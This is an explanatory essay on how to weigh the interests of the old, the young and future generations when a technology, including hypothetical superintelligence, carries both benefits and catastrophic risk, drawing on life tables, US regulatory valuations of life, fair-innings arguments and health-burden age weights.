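# How to weigh the old, the young and future generations when a technology brings both benefits and risks

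## How a risky technology divides people by age

A new technology can save some lives and endanger others, and the people it helps often differ in age from the people it endangers. Someone who may not live another year gains most from a cure that arrives this year. Someone with seventy years ahead has more to lose if the same cure turns out to be deadly, and has time to wait for a safer version. People who do not exist yet would never be born if a catastrophe ended humanity, though philosophers dispute whether that is a loss *to them*. The question of how to weigh these interests has come up over vaccines, nuclear waste and fossil fuels. In recent years much of the discussion has concerned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, which might end ageing and might also kill everyone.

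In this section, "the old" are living people with few expected years left, "the young" are living people with many, and "the unborn", or "future generations", are people who do not yet exist. Taken literally, this counts a 30-year-old with a terminal illness as old. The definition suits arguments about who has time to wait, but it works less well for arguments about how much life a person has already had.

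### Why the same bet suits an 80-year-old and not a child

Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, give the figures for one rich country. An American aged 80 could expect 9.4 more years and had a 4.6% chance of dying before turning 81. A ten-year-old could expect 69.5 more years and had a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of dying within the year. (The tables apply the death rates of 2024 to a whole lifetime, so they understate the child's prospects if medicine keeps improving.)

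Suppose there is only one chance to use a treatment that would either give everyone another 100 years of life, an invented number, or kill everyone on the day of its release. An 80-year-old who can otherwise expect 9.4 more years would live longer on average with the treatment as long as the chance of disaster is below about 91%. For a ten-year-old, who can otherwise expect about 70 more years, the limit is about 30%. At a 50% chance of disaster, the treatment would therefore raise the 80-year-old's expected years of life and lower the ten-year-old's. This calculation ignores people's dislike of risk, and few people of any age would actually accept a 50% chance of immediate death.

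The gap between old and young narrows as the possible gain in lifespan grows. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) takes success to mean about 1,400 further years of life, which puts both limits on acceptable risk at 95% or higher. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a risk of death that builds up day by day. The comparison fits the 80-year-old well. The ten-year-old has the same fatal condition but about seventy years to go, and so can wait for a safer operation.

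If the benefit is large enough, the 80-year-old and the child differ in how much they lose by waiting. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% today and another year of work would reduce it to 9%. Launching today gives each of them a 90% chance of surviving. If the launch is delayed, the 80-year-old has a 95.4% chance of living through the year and then a 91% chance of surviving the launch, or 86.8% overall. The child's overall chance rises to 91.0%. The year's work would have to cut the risk by about 4.4 percentage points for the 80-year-old to break even, but only by a hundredth of a point for the child.

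The mortality hazard is the chance of dying in a given year. If it stayed the same at every age, remaining life expectancy would be one divided by the hazard. Bostrom gets 1,400 years this way, since healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of about 0.07%, and 1 / 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. But real hazards rise with age. Dividing one by the 80-year-old's 4.6% gives almost 22 years, more than twice the figure in the life table, because it ignores the rise in yearly risk to 13.8% by age 90. For the child, the same calculation gives about 10,000 years, which is useless as an estimate. A constant hazard makes sense as an average over a whole population, or for a world in which people have stopped ageing.

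If the damage from a technology comes twenty years after its benefits, then at 2024 death rates an 80-year-old has a 3.6% chance of being alive when it happens, and a ten-year-old has a 98.7% chance.

All these calculations are based on self-interest, but people also care about others. Bostrom points out that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later launch than they would from self-interest alone, and a young person may want an earlier one for their parents' sake.

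### Three ways for benefits and harms to fall

As Bostrom describes it, superintelligence could benefit everyone now alive, but the old would benefit only if it came soon, and a failed launch would kill people of every age at once.

Other technologies benefit the old but harm the young. *Justice between Age Groups* (Daniels 1983), a philosopher's study of American health care, gives an example in which the young may be worse off solely because of how society pays for a technology. Hospitals used life-prolonging machines, such as dialysis machines, wherever they could, which meant more often on elderly patients. Meanwhile, governments short of money tightened Medicaid, the public insurance that mostly served poor young women and children, and cut school nutrition programmes. The Covid-19 vaccines raised the problem more directly, since the old stood to gain most from them and some of the rare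 side effects fell on young people.

People alive now use the electricity from nuclear power, but the spent fuel will stay dangerous to future generations for many thousands of years. Burning coal also benefits people now and harms those born later, though over a shorter period. Daniels notes that people not yet born have no vote or lobby, unlike the age groups that compete for public money today.

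Nuclear waste may injure people who will one day exist, but extinction would prevent future people from existing at all, so it is much less clear who the victims are. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those who already exist, so the absence of billions of future people is not in itself a reason to avoid extinction. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might come to exist also affect how good an outcome is. Population ethics is the part of ethics that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist.

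Longtermism, the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter a great deal or most of all, usually draws on an impersonal view. Bostrom's timing paper sets that view aside and considers only existing people. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds this restriction startling because Bostrom's earlier work on the quadrillions of people who might live in the far future helped to found longtermism. Bostrom is open about the restriction and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, but the choice matters a great deal because superintelligence also puts the unborn at risk, and a sum over existing people gives that risk no weight.

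### Age groups and birth cohorts

An age group is everyone of a given age at one moment, such as the 80-year-olds of 2026. A birth cohort is everyone born in a given period, such as the people born in 1946. People move through age groups as they get older but stay in the same birth cohort all their lives. In 2026 the two examples contain nearly the same people, so the ideas are easy to confuse. In 2036 the 80-year-olds will be different people, and the 1946 cohort will be turning 90.

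Daniels argues that treating people differently by age can be fair because everyone ages. Health insurance that covers all ages moves money from the young, who need little care, to the old, who need a lot. Over a lifetime the same people pay in and later collect, so the scheme works more like saving than like one group paying for another. The same reasoning can defend rationing by age. Suppose a health service reserves some expensive life-extending treatments for younger patients and spends the savings on better support in old age. Each member gets a better chance of reaching old age but gives up a chance of prolonging it, and a person might sensibly choose that for their own life. This reasoning cannot defend rationing by race or sex, because people do not pass from one race or sex to another as they age.

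The argument holds only if the rule lasts. Daniels discusses a British practice of denying kidney dialysis to patients over 65. For someone who grew up under such a rule, a gain at 40 matched the loss at 70, but someone who was already 70 when the machines arrived had only the loss. Daniels treats this unfairness between birth cohorts as a separate problem, which also arises when changes in economic growth or birth rates give one cohort a worse return on its contributions than another.

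Launching a technology that may kill everyone is a one-time decision rather than a lasting rule. People born in 2016 face it at ten and people born in 1946 face it at eighty, and neither group will ever face it at the other's age. Even if each launch happens once, a society's general caution about new technology can be a lasting rule, and people gain from that caution as children and lose from it when they are old and waiting for a cure. This reasoning seems right for medicines, which come up for approval every year, but it is much weaker for a technology that would end ageing. Nobody would grow old in the familiar way after a success, and nobody would be left after a failure, so the gains and losses would not even out over a life in either case.

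Daniels's approach fails for the unborn because it relies on prudence about one's own life. No living person will ever belong to a future generation, so prudence gives no direct reason to save anything for them.

### Counting lives and weighting them

Comparing effects on people of different ages requires a common unit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is one year in full health. Years in poorer health count as fractions, so ten years at half of full health make five QALYs. Government economists more often use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people will pay an average of $100 each to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they will together pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.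 Saving a healthy child is worth several times as much as saving an 80-year-old when measured in QALYs, but the same when one value of a statistical life is used for everybody.

Some views then add weights. One is prioritarianism, which holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, traces the definition to the philosopher Derek Parfit and stresses that the extra weight attaches to the benefit itself. A prioritarian would therefore favour a poor person over a rich one even if both got the same good out of a hundred dollars. This can be confused with the ordinary point that the poor person gets more good out of the money. Applying the view to age also requires deciding who is worse off, the person with the least time left or the person who has had the least life so far.

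The idea of fair innings, a phrase from cricket, favours the young. Under this idea, everyone is entitled to a normal lifespan, traditionally about seventy years, so people who have not reached that age have the stronger claim.

### The delay case

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and about 62 million of them die each year, or 170,000 a day. A hypothetical technology would prevent these deaths, but launching it might kill everyone. Spending a year making it safer before launch would lower that risk by *d* percentage points, so a fall from 10% to 9% means *d* = 1. People disagree about how large *d* must be to justify the wait.

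The round figures are slightly out of date. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, a regularly updated Our World in Data page, give 8.2 billion people and 63 million deaths for 2025. *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for demographic studies, gives 8.30 billion people in 2026 and 7.7 deaths per 1,000, or about 64 million deaths a year and 175,000 a day. Both use the UN's World Population Prospects 2024, still the latest edition. The newer figures raise the share of people who die each year from 0.76% to 0.77%, which is too small a change to affect any argument, so the older round numbers will do.

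Based on INED's birth and infant mortality rates, about 3.4 million of the people who die in a year of waiting are babies under one. But the United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will come at age 80 or later, up from 17% in 1995. Death rates also vary by region. INED gives 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people in Europe, where 21% of the population is 65 or over, and 7.5 in Africa, where under 4% is. A year's delay would therefore lose about 50% more lives per head in Europe than in Africa.

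The case is deliberately simplified. It assumes that the technology works immediately and for everybody, so a launch today saves the people who would have died tomorrow. A disaster, if it comes, kills everyone on the same day. Nothing else changes during the year of waiting, so there is no war, rival launch or separate medical advance. Somebody is able to choose, knows *d*, and will launch when the year is over. Real decisions meet none of these conditions fully, and the assumption that the benefits reach everyone at once probably favors the old most.

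The case also leaves open how much longer people would live if the technology saved them. That number matters to a view that counts years of life rather than deaths, because giving an 80-year-old another 9.4 years is a much smaller gain than ending ageing. The case also does not specify how many people would be born in the centuries after a safe launch. That number is irrelevant on a person-affecting view but almost entirely determines the answer on a longtermist one. Each view of whose lives should weigh more therefore gives its own answer for *d*.

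## The view that every life counts the same at any age

The simplest way to settle the delay case is to count deaths regardless of age. On this view, a death at 85 matters as much as a death at 15, so nobody has to decide how many extra years make one person's claim stronger than another's.

*The Value of Life* (Harris, 1985) makes a well-known argument that every life counts the same at any age. Everyone who wants to go on living, whether they are 17 or 70, values the rest of their life, and hardly anyone knows how long that will be. Six months may be as precious to one person as sixty years are to another, because it is all the time that person has. For Harris, ending a life is wrong because it thwarts someone's wish to go on living. Two people who wish this equally strongly suffer the same injustice if others cut their lives short, so a rescuer who can save only one of them should choose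 without preference, such as by drawing lots.

Harris's argument covers illness as well as age. Suppose someone with terminal cancer and six months to live is hurt in an accident, and rescuers who cannot treat everybody pass this person over because of the cancer. Harris calls this a double injustice, since the first misfortune becomes the reason for the second. Harris also imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, and doubts that rescuers should shout "youngest first!"

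Age weights also strike many people as an insult. Doctors who prefer younger patients may do so only because those patients have more years to gain, but an older patient can easily take this to mean that they are worth less. Human-rights law gives this worry some support. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits age discrimination. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to life and forbids distinctions by race, sex and "other status", though it does not mention age. Neither document settles who should get the last hospital bed, and EU law allows some differences in treatment by age, such as retirement ages, if there is a good enough reason.

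### The value of a statistical life

Governments have to take a position on this when they compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it would prevent. US agencies do so with the value of a statistical life (VSL):

VSL = average amount each person would pay ÷ reduction in each person's risk of death

*How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service guide for lawmakers, gives an example in which people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is then $50 ÷ 0.00001, or $5 million. A rule that removes this risk for 500,000 people prevents five deaths on average, so its benefit is $25 million.

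If an agency instead used $3 million for older people, and all 500,000 were old, the benefit would fall to $15 million. A rule costing $20 million would then fail, though it would pass if the same number of young people were affected.

People of different ages may be willing to pay different amounts to reduce their risk of death, even when a single value of a statistical life (VSL) is applied to all of them. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economists, lists age and health among the characteristics that may affect these amounts. An 80-year-old has fewer years to gain than a 30-year-old, but may have savings and little else to spend them on. Evidence on the very old is thin because many estimates come from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

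The White House budget office says in Circular A-4, its rules for regulatory analysis, that the value of a statistical life (VSL) covers only small risks and has "no application to an identifiable individual". The VSL is therefore a poor tool for the delay case, where everyone might face a 10% chance of death. Counting lives directly avoids this problem.

### The "senior death discount"

In September 2002 EPA published an analysis of Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's proposal to cut pollution from power plants. The main estimate in EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2002) used $6 million for each death avoided, regardless of age. An alternative estimate started from $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million, or 37% less, for people over 70. A Canadian analysis in 2000 had already used a value 25% lower for people over 65, and in 2001 the European Commission had recommended a value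 of a statistical life that falls with age.

EPA took the 37% from British survey work by the economist Michael Jones-Lee, which implied that a 70-year-old would pay 63% as much as a 40-year-old for the same cut in risk. Later work by Jones-Lee put this at 92%, which would have made the older group's figure about $3.4 million. EPA chose the lower number to show the largest effect an age adjustment could have.

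The $2.3 million was only a starting point, and EPA's remaining steps produced a higher value for the old than for the young. EPA converted both figures into values per year of life, spreading the older group's over 10 years and the younger group's over 35. This gave $258,000 for an older person's year and $163,000 for a younger person's. EPA then assumed that most victims of air pollution lose five years of life, whatever their age. For 2010 this gave about $1.4 million for most deaths at 65 or over and $880,000 for most deaths below that age.

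The alternative estimate put the benefits of Clear Skies in 2020 at $14 billion, against $96 billion in the main estimate. Most of that gap had other causes, since the alternative counted 7,200 deaths avoided instead of 11,900 and valued most of them as a loss of only five years of life. Both totals were well above the expected cost of $6.5 billion.

Few of these details reached the public. In April 2003 EPA held a hearing in Los Angeles on protecting older people from pollution. Protesters wore stickers reading "Senior Discount, 37% Off", the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*. One protester, 67-year-old Jim Dawson, brought his 87-year-old mother in her wheelchair and asked what family would put a price on the life of a grandparent. John Graham, the White House official in charge of regulation, correctly replied that recent rules had valued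 a year of life at $273,000 for people over 65 and $172,000 for everyone else, but this did not calm the protesters.

Christine Todd Whitman, the head of EPA, announced on 7 May that the agency would stop using the adjustment. Senator Joe Lieberman still wrote to Graham on 20 May, calling the discount "immoral and discriminatory" in a letter printed in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* (2003). Ten days later Graham told all agencies to drop the discount. His stated reasons, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003), were that American researchers had found no meaningful difference by age in what people would pay and that Jones-Lee no longer defended the old figure. Congress then barred agencies from spending that year's money on analyses that valued adult deaths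 differently by age, but the ban did not cover children.

The episode is good evidence that an open discount on older lives is hard to sustain politically, but weaker evidence about what is fair. Many of the protesters were old themselves, environmental groups had a separate dispute with the administration over pollution, and the discount came from a survey about money, so nobody had offered a moral argument for it. The indirect adjustments also continued after the outcry. The alternative estimate in EPA's *Technical Addendum* (2003), published that September, still allowed for the health and likely remaining years of the people affected.

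### US guidance in 2026

The budget office issued Circular A-4 in the same month and told agencies not to adjust the value of a statistical life for age. It also suggested a second calculation in years of life, with a higher value per year for older people. The Congressional Research Service showed that even a much higher value per year may still leave older people with a lower total than younger people. At $400,000 a year, someone with 15 years left counts for $6 million, while at $200,000 a year someone with 40 years left counts for $8 million.

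A new version of the circular applied from March 2024, but the budget office rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the instruction not to adjust the VSL for age is in force. The health department follows the 2003 text. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the department's current VSL as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The department also values each year of life at $611,000. On that basis, with future years discounted at 3%, an 80-year-old's remaining 9.4 years are worth about $5 million and a ten-year-old's 69.5 years about $18 million.

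The Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2024 guidance included a calculation that valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million each. The commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages (Federal Register, 2026). The support for doubling came from four surveys, some of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando, and the value assigned to a person would have halved on their 18th birthday. The commissioners also worried about neglecting older people, and cited an article that mentioned the outcry of 2003.

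In January 2026, EPA stopped putting any dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The agency therefore no longer assigns a dollar value to preventing deaths from these pollutants, which were the main issue in Clear Skies, whatever the person's age.

### The head-count answer to the delay case

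Let *P* be the chance of disaster if the technology launches today. Launching today would kill 8.2 billion × *P* people on average. Waiting a year would cost 62 million lives, and the later launch would then kill 8.2 billion × (*P* − *d*) on average. The two totals are equal when

*d* = 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points

Someone who counts every life the same should wait a year if the work done in that year would save more lives, on average, than the 62 million lost by waiting, and otherwise launch. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million lives on average, so waiting is worth it. Lowering it from 10% to 9.5% would save only 41 million, so launching now is better.

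The exact threshold is lower, because people who die during the year of waiting cannot also die in the disaster. It is about 0.69 percentage points if the risk starts at 10%, and 0.38 if it starts at 50%.

Whether to launch now or wait depends much more on how fast the risk is falling than on how high it is. Suppose the risk is 30% and falling by half a point a year. Waiting another year would save more lives than it lost only if the risk were falling by more than 0.53 points a year, so a strict head count favors launching today, although 2.5 billion people would die on average. Many people would still call the launch reckless, perhaps for reasons that a head count of living people leaves out. They may think the loss of everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, or they may care about people who are not born yet.

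In the debate about AI, some people hold a similar rule, that development should slow down only if each year of delay lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Critics object that a society that followed this rule consistently would probably destroy itself. If it accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year, its chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and would pass 50% after 69 years. At 0.76% a year, the chance over a century would still be about 53%.

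This objection applies to a society that takes a new gamble every year, but the delay case contains only one. The defenders reply that once superintelligence has arrived safely, few other choices of this kind will remain. They can also reply that the threshold is the share of people who die each year, so it falls as soon as a technology succeeds in saving them. If yearly deaths dropped to 0.07% of the population, roughly the rate among healthy young adults today, the threshold would drop to 0.07 percentage points. Accepting that much risk every year for a century would give a 7% chance of extinction. The objection still has force against people who treat 1% as a fixed level of acceptable risk, and against a series of risky technologies that each deliver only part of the benefit.

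### One dose, a 95-year-old and a 5-year-old

Suppose a 95-year-old and a 5-year-old both need the last dose of a life-saving drug. The child can expect to live over seventy more years, and the 95-year-old perhaps three. If every life counts the same, they should draw lots. Harris admits that this is hard to accept, and gives the similar example of a two-day-old baby and a 90-year-old grandmother.

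Harris makes one exception. Both patients would suffer the same injustice in losing a life they want to keep, but only the child would also miss a fair innings, so the child should get the dose. Harris would still draw lots between patients of 30 and 40, and would use the exception only when it is impossible to save everyone. But many of the people who would die during a year's delay have already had their seventy years, so someone who accepts the exception can no longer simply divide 62 million deaths by 8.2 billion people.

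A stricter defender would refuse the exception and keep the lottery. Some 95-year-olds would gladly give up the dose, so it makes sense to ask them, but their willingness does not justify overruling those who want it. Harris points out that insisting on one's last few months is selfish only if those months matter less than someone else's years, which is the point in dispute.

In June 2003 Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the same problem to critics of the senior discount. Two fires break out at once, and a fire chief with one pump can save either 11 people in a nursing home or 10 toddlers. Hahn and Wallsten thought the chief should obviously save the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would have enough pumps for both. That is a fair point about pollution rules, since a government can usually spend more,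 but it does not help decide who should get a single dose.

A more general objection is that this view ignores the size of the benefit. Harris describes one drug that would give 120,000 cancer patients an extra month and another that would give 1,000 patients ten more years. Most people would choose the second, which is a problem for the view that length of life should not count. Chappell argues in *Against "Saving Lives"* that equal respect for persons does not require treating all extensions of life as equal. If one more year for one person counts as much as twenty more years for another, the first person's interests get far too much weight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, made the related point in 2004 that programs can only extend lives, not save them for good.

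Harris replies that counting years has odd results too. If everyone lives to 70, it would favor saving one 15-year-old, who has 55 years left, over two 45-year-olds, who have 50 years left between them. It would also favor giving 121,000 people one more month each over giving 1,000 people ten more years each, because the first adds up to 121,000 months and the second to 120,000. These examples do show that adding up years can go wrong, but the second doesn't help Harris's case, because a strict head count would also favor the 121,000 people.

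Harris also argues that saving years is an illusion. If the population is stable, somebody new replaces each person who dies, so the world contains the same number of years of life whoever survives. But a stable population also contains the same number of people whoever survives, so the same reasoning would make saving a life pointless, which Harris does not believe. The argument also fails for a technology that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to replace the dead.

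## The view that the young should come first

People who would give the last dose to a 5-year-old rather than a 95-year-old usually have two reasons. The child has more years to lose, and has had fewer so far. Because both reasons favour the child, they are easy to mistake for a single argument, but they lead to different conclusions in the delay case.

One might put the young first because they have more life to lose, or because they have had less life so far. *Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Greg Bognar that separates these two reasons. A doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients, aged 20 and 70. Either patient would live ten more years in good health with the drug and die without it. Both would lose the same amount, so somebody who cares only about the size of the loss should toss a coin. Somebody who still wants to save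 the 20-year-old must be relying on the fact that the 70-year-old has already had fifty more years of life.

Below, the "loss argument" is the one about what people would lose, and the "fairness argument" is the one about what they have already had. A 30-year-old with a terminal illness comes after a healthy 60-year-old under the loss argument but before one under the fairness argument.

### Death as the loss of future years

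The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot be bad for the person who dies, since nobody is left for it to be bad for. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel reopened the question in 1970. McMahan, in the *Foreword* to *Saving People from the Harm of Death*, describes the reply that came to dominate the debate, which philosophers call the deprivation account. On this account, we compare the life a person had with the life they would have had without that death. If the longer life would have been better, the death was bad for them, even though they no longer exist.

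The simplest version measures how bad a death is by the amount of good life it takes away. If a 20-year-old would have had 60 more good years and a 65-year-old would have had 15, the first death is four times as bad as the second.

Counting quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) applies the same idea to public spending. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Saving the 20-year-old gains more years of life, 60 against 30, but saving the 70-year-olds saves more lives. To allow for poor health, the British health service at the time counted a year with moderately impaired mobility as 0.85 of a healthy year.

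Adding up quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gives no weight to age itself. It favors the young only when they have more years left, as they usually do. QALYs count a year lived with a disability as worth less than a year in full health, though someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does. Persad and colleagues also object that adding up QALYs ignores how they are distributed. Treating appendicitis gives a few people many QALYs each, while capping teeth gives many people a tiny fraction of one. The totals could be equal, but most people would treat the appendicitis.

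The loss argument faces its biggest difficulty at the start of life. If a death is worse the more good years it takes away, then the worst time to die is just after beginning to exist. That would make a newborn's death worse than a 20-year-old's and, if we begin to exist before birth, a fetus's death worse still, which few people believe.

### Why losing life may be worst in youth

McMahan's answer starts from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. One of three identical triplets is dying, and both brothers have lost the use of their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon moves half of the dying man's brain into each brother's body. People can survive with one hemisphere, so the man would have survived a single transplant. But two transplants leave two different people, and he cannot be both. Parfit concluded that the man ceases to exist but keeps most of what makes survival worth wanting. On this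 view, what matters is the links between a person now and a person later, such as memories, desires, beliefs and character.

Unlike identity, these links come in degrees. In the account that McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, defends, the strength of a person's present interest in a future benefit depends on two things:

strength of interest = size of the benefit × strength of the links to oneself at that time

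Suppose, with invented figures, that a newborn has 80 years ahead but only a tenth of the full links to its later self. Multiplying the two gives a score of 8. A 20-year-old with 60 years ahead and seven tenths of the links scores 42, and a 70-year-old with 15 years ahead and nine tenths scores 13.5. The loss is worst in youth, because a newborn has almost nothing in common with the adult it would become and a 70-year-old has far fewer years left. Philosophers use "gradualism" for any view on which death matters more with age up to some point and less after that.

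McMahan's account explains a common belief well, but it has trouble with prenatal injury. If a fetus has only a weak interest in its future, it seems to have only a weak interest in avoiding an injury that will disable it for life. McMahan originally replied that the injury frustrates many strong interests the person will have later, but now thinks this reply fails in many cases. A woman with spina bifida may have a career, a partner and children that she would never have had without it. The things she cares about are then better served by her actual life than by one without the condition, so she may have no reason to regret it.

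Other philosophers agree with McMahan that an infant's death is less bad than a young adult's, but they don't accept his reasons. Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, finds a problem with each of two readings of McMahan's account and defends the ranking in a different way. Tim Campbell has attacked the ranking itself, and McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, stands by it.

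### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease studies

For about twenty years, the best-known statistics on world health included a peak in youth. The Global Burden of Disease studies estimate how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Their unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the choices behind the unit, and one of them was to count a year for more at some ages than at others. A later study of tuberculosis, *Pulmonary impairment after tuberculosis and its contribution to TB burden*, gives the weight for a year lived at age *x* as

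weight = 0.1658 × *x* × e^(−0.04*x*)

The weight is zero at birth, peaks at age 25 (1 ÷ 0.04), and then falls slowly. A year at age 5 counts as about 0.68 ordinary years, a year at 25 as 1.52, and a year at 80 as 0.54.

Murray reasoned that children and old people depend on adults in the middle of life, so an adult's good health helps others too. This had little to do with loss or fairness. Persad and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would justify extra weight for high earners and for people who look after others. Committees in Seattle did something similar in the 1960s when they gave scarce dialysis machines to parents and churchgoers first.

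WHO's *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs* reports that the original study for 1990 used age weights, the 2001–02 edition weighted all ages equally, and the 2004 update brought the age weights back. After years of criticism, the team behind the study for 2010 consulted 21 philosophers, ethicists and economists about the value judgements in the DALY, then dropped the age weights and a 3% discount on future years. Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, adopted the same simpler unit for the World Health Organization, saying it was easier to explain and use.

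There is also a good argument of principle for the change, which is that a 25-year-old's usefulness to other people does not belong in a measure of how much health a disease takes away. But the change was not neutral between views about which deaths are worst. Under the old method, an infant's death counted as 33 DALYs and a death between the ages of 5 and 20 as about 36. The new method assumes a life expectancy at birth of 92 years, so a newborn's death counts as 92 and a 20-year-old's as about 72.

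The studies now follow the simplest deprivation account from birth onwards. McMahan points out that a health ministry relying on these figures would spend far more on diseases that kill babies and less on those that kill older children and young adults. In these figures, a death just before birth also counts as no loss and a death just after it as the greatest possible loss, though the baby has hardly changed in between.

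### The claim to a fair innings

The fairness argument starts from how much life people have already had. Harris, who brought the phrase "fair innings" into debates on health care, argued that people below a threshold age should have an equal chance to reach it, and that any years beyond it are a bonus they may have to give up for others. The health economist Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, described a common feeling that people who die before seventy or so have been cheated, and that people who live longer are "living on borrowed time".

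Williams wanted to quantify this feeling. As Persad and colleagues describe the proposal, the strength of a patient's claim depends on how many years short of a normal lifespan the patient would die without treatment. With a norm of 70, a dying 30-year-old falls short by 40 years, a 40-year-old by 30 and a 65-year-old by 5. Harris would draw lots between the first two, since both are below the threshold, while Williams would favour the 30-year-old.

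Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, then bioethicists at the US National Institutes of Health, set out to design a system for allocating treatments that are always scarce, such as donor hearts. They considered eight simple principles and rejected two outright. "First come, first served" favours patients with money and connections, who hear about a treatment sooner and can travel to it. "Sickest first" ignores how much the treatment will help, as well as patients who are less sick now but will be just as sick next year.

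Their own proposal, the complete lives system, combines five principles:

- Younger people come first.
- A patient's prognosis counts.
- Saving more lives is better than saving fewer.
- Lotteries decide between patients with roughly equal claims.
- In a public health emergency, people whose work saves others get priority.

Persad and colleagues plotted how a person's chance of treatment would vary with age under their proposal. The chance is low for infants, climbs through childhood, is highest from about 15 to 40, and then falls towards old age. The curve looks a little like the old DALY weights, but the reasons differ. They hold that a year of life is worth the same to people of any age, and that justice requires spreading the years fairly.

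Prognosis counts in the system, so a 20-year-old with a few weeks to live gets no special priority. The system therefore combines the fairness argument with the loss argument. But it has no fixed weights, so it does not determine the choice between one 20-year-old and three 70-year-olds, which its designers call unclear.

They answer the charge of ageism partly with Daniels's point that everyone ages, which has little force in a one-time decision such as the delay case. They add that it would be ageist to treat 65-year-olds differently because of a stereotype, but not because they have had more years. This second reply applies even to a one-time decision, since a 65-year-old has lived forty years longer than a 25-year-old.

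Another reason to doubt how far the system applies to the delay case is that Persad and colleagues designed it for hearts and vaccines, where giving one person a heart or a dose means denying it to someone else. They also thought it premature to apply the system to health care as a whole. A successful launch would save everybody, so no one would have to ration it. The idea that people who have not had a complete life have a stronger claim still applies.

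### Scoring whole lives

Prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, makes this view precise. Adler and colleagues apply it to whole lifetimes, so someone who would die at 20 counts as much worse off than someone who would die at 70. They score each person's lifetime well-being with a concave function, which rises more slowly as well-being increases, so an extra ten years adds more to the score of a short life than to the score of a long one.

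Suppose a policy would cut the risk of dying this year by 1 in 1,000 for a 20-year-old and for a 70-year-old. The table shows a score for what each would gain by surviving, first if both would live another 10 years, as in Bognar's example, and then if the 20-year-old would live another 60 years and the 70-year-old another 15, which is closer to normal. For simplicity, the scores count only length of life. They also leave out the 1 in 1,000 chance, since multiplying every score by it would not change the ratios.

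| How lives are scored | 20-year-old | 70-year-old | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Both gain 10 years** | | | |
| Years | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Square root of lifespan | √30 − √20 = 1.00 | √80 − √70 = 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Logarithm of lifespan | ln 30 − ln 20 = 0.41 | ln 80 − ln 70 = 0.13 | 3.0 |
| **Gains of 60 and 15 years** | | | |
| Years | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Square root of lifespan | √80 − √20 = 4.47 | √85 − √70 = 0.85 | 5.2 |
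| Logarithm of lifespan | ln 80 − ln 20 = 1.39 | ln 85 − ln 70 = 0.19 | 7.1 |

Adding up years treats the two patients in Bognar's example equally. Taking the square root of each patient's total years of life makes the 20-year-old's gain count 1.7 times as much, and taking the logarithm makes it count three times as much. When the 20-year-old also has more years to gain, the two arguments reinforce each other. Adler and colleagues prove that any function of this shape gives a younger person more priority over an older one with the same income and risks than adding up expected well-being does.

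Nothing in ethics determines which function is right. Adler and colleagues also use a steeper one, minus one divided by the lifetime score, which would make the 20-year-old in Bognar's example count about nine times as much. Some people will see this freedom as a weakness, but adding up plain years is also a choice, since it amounts to using a straight line.

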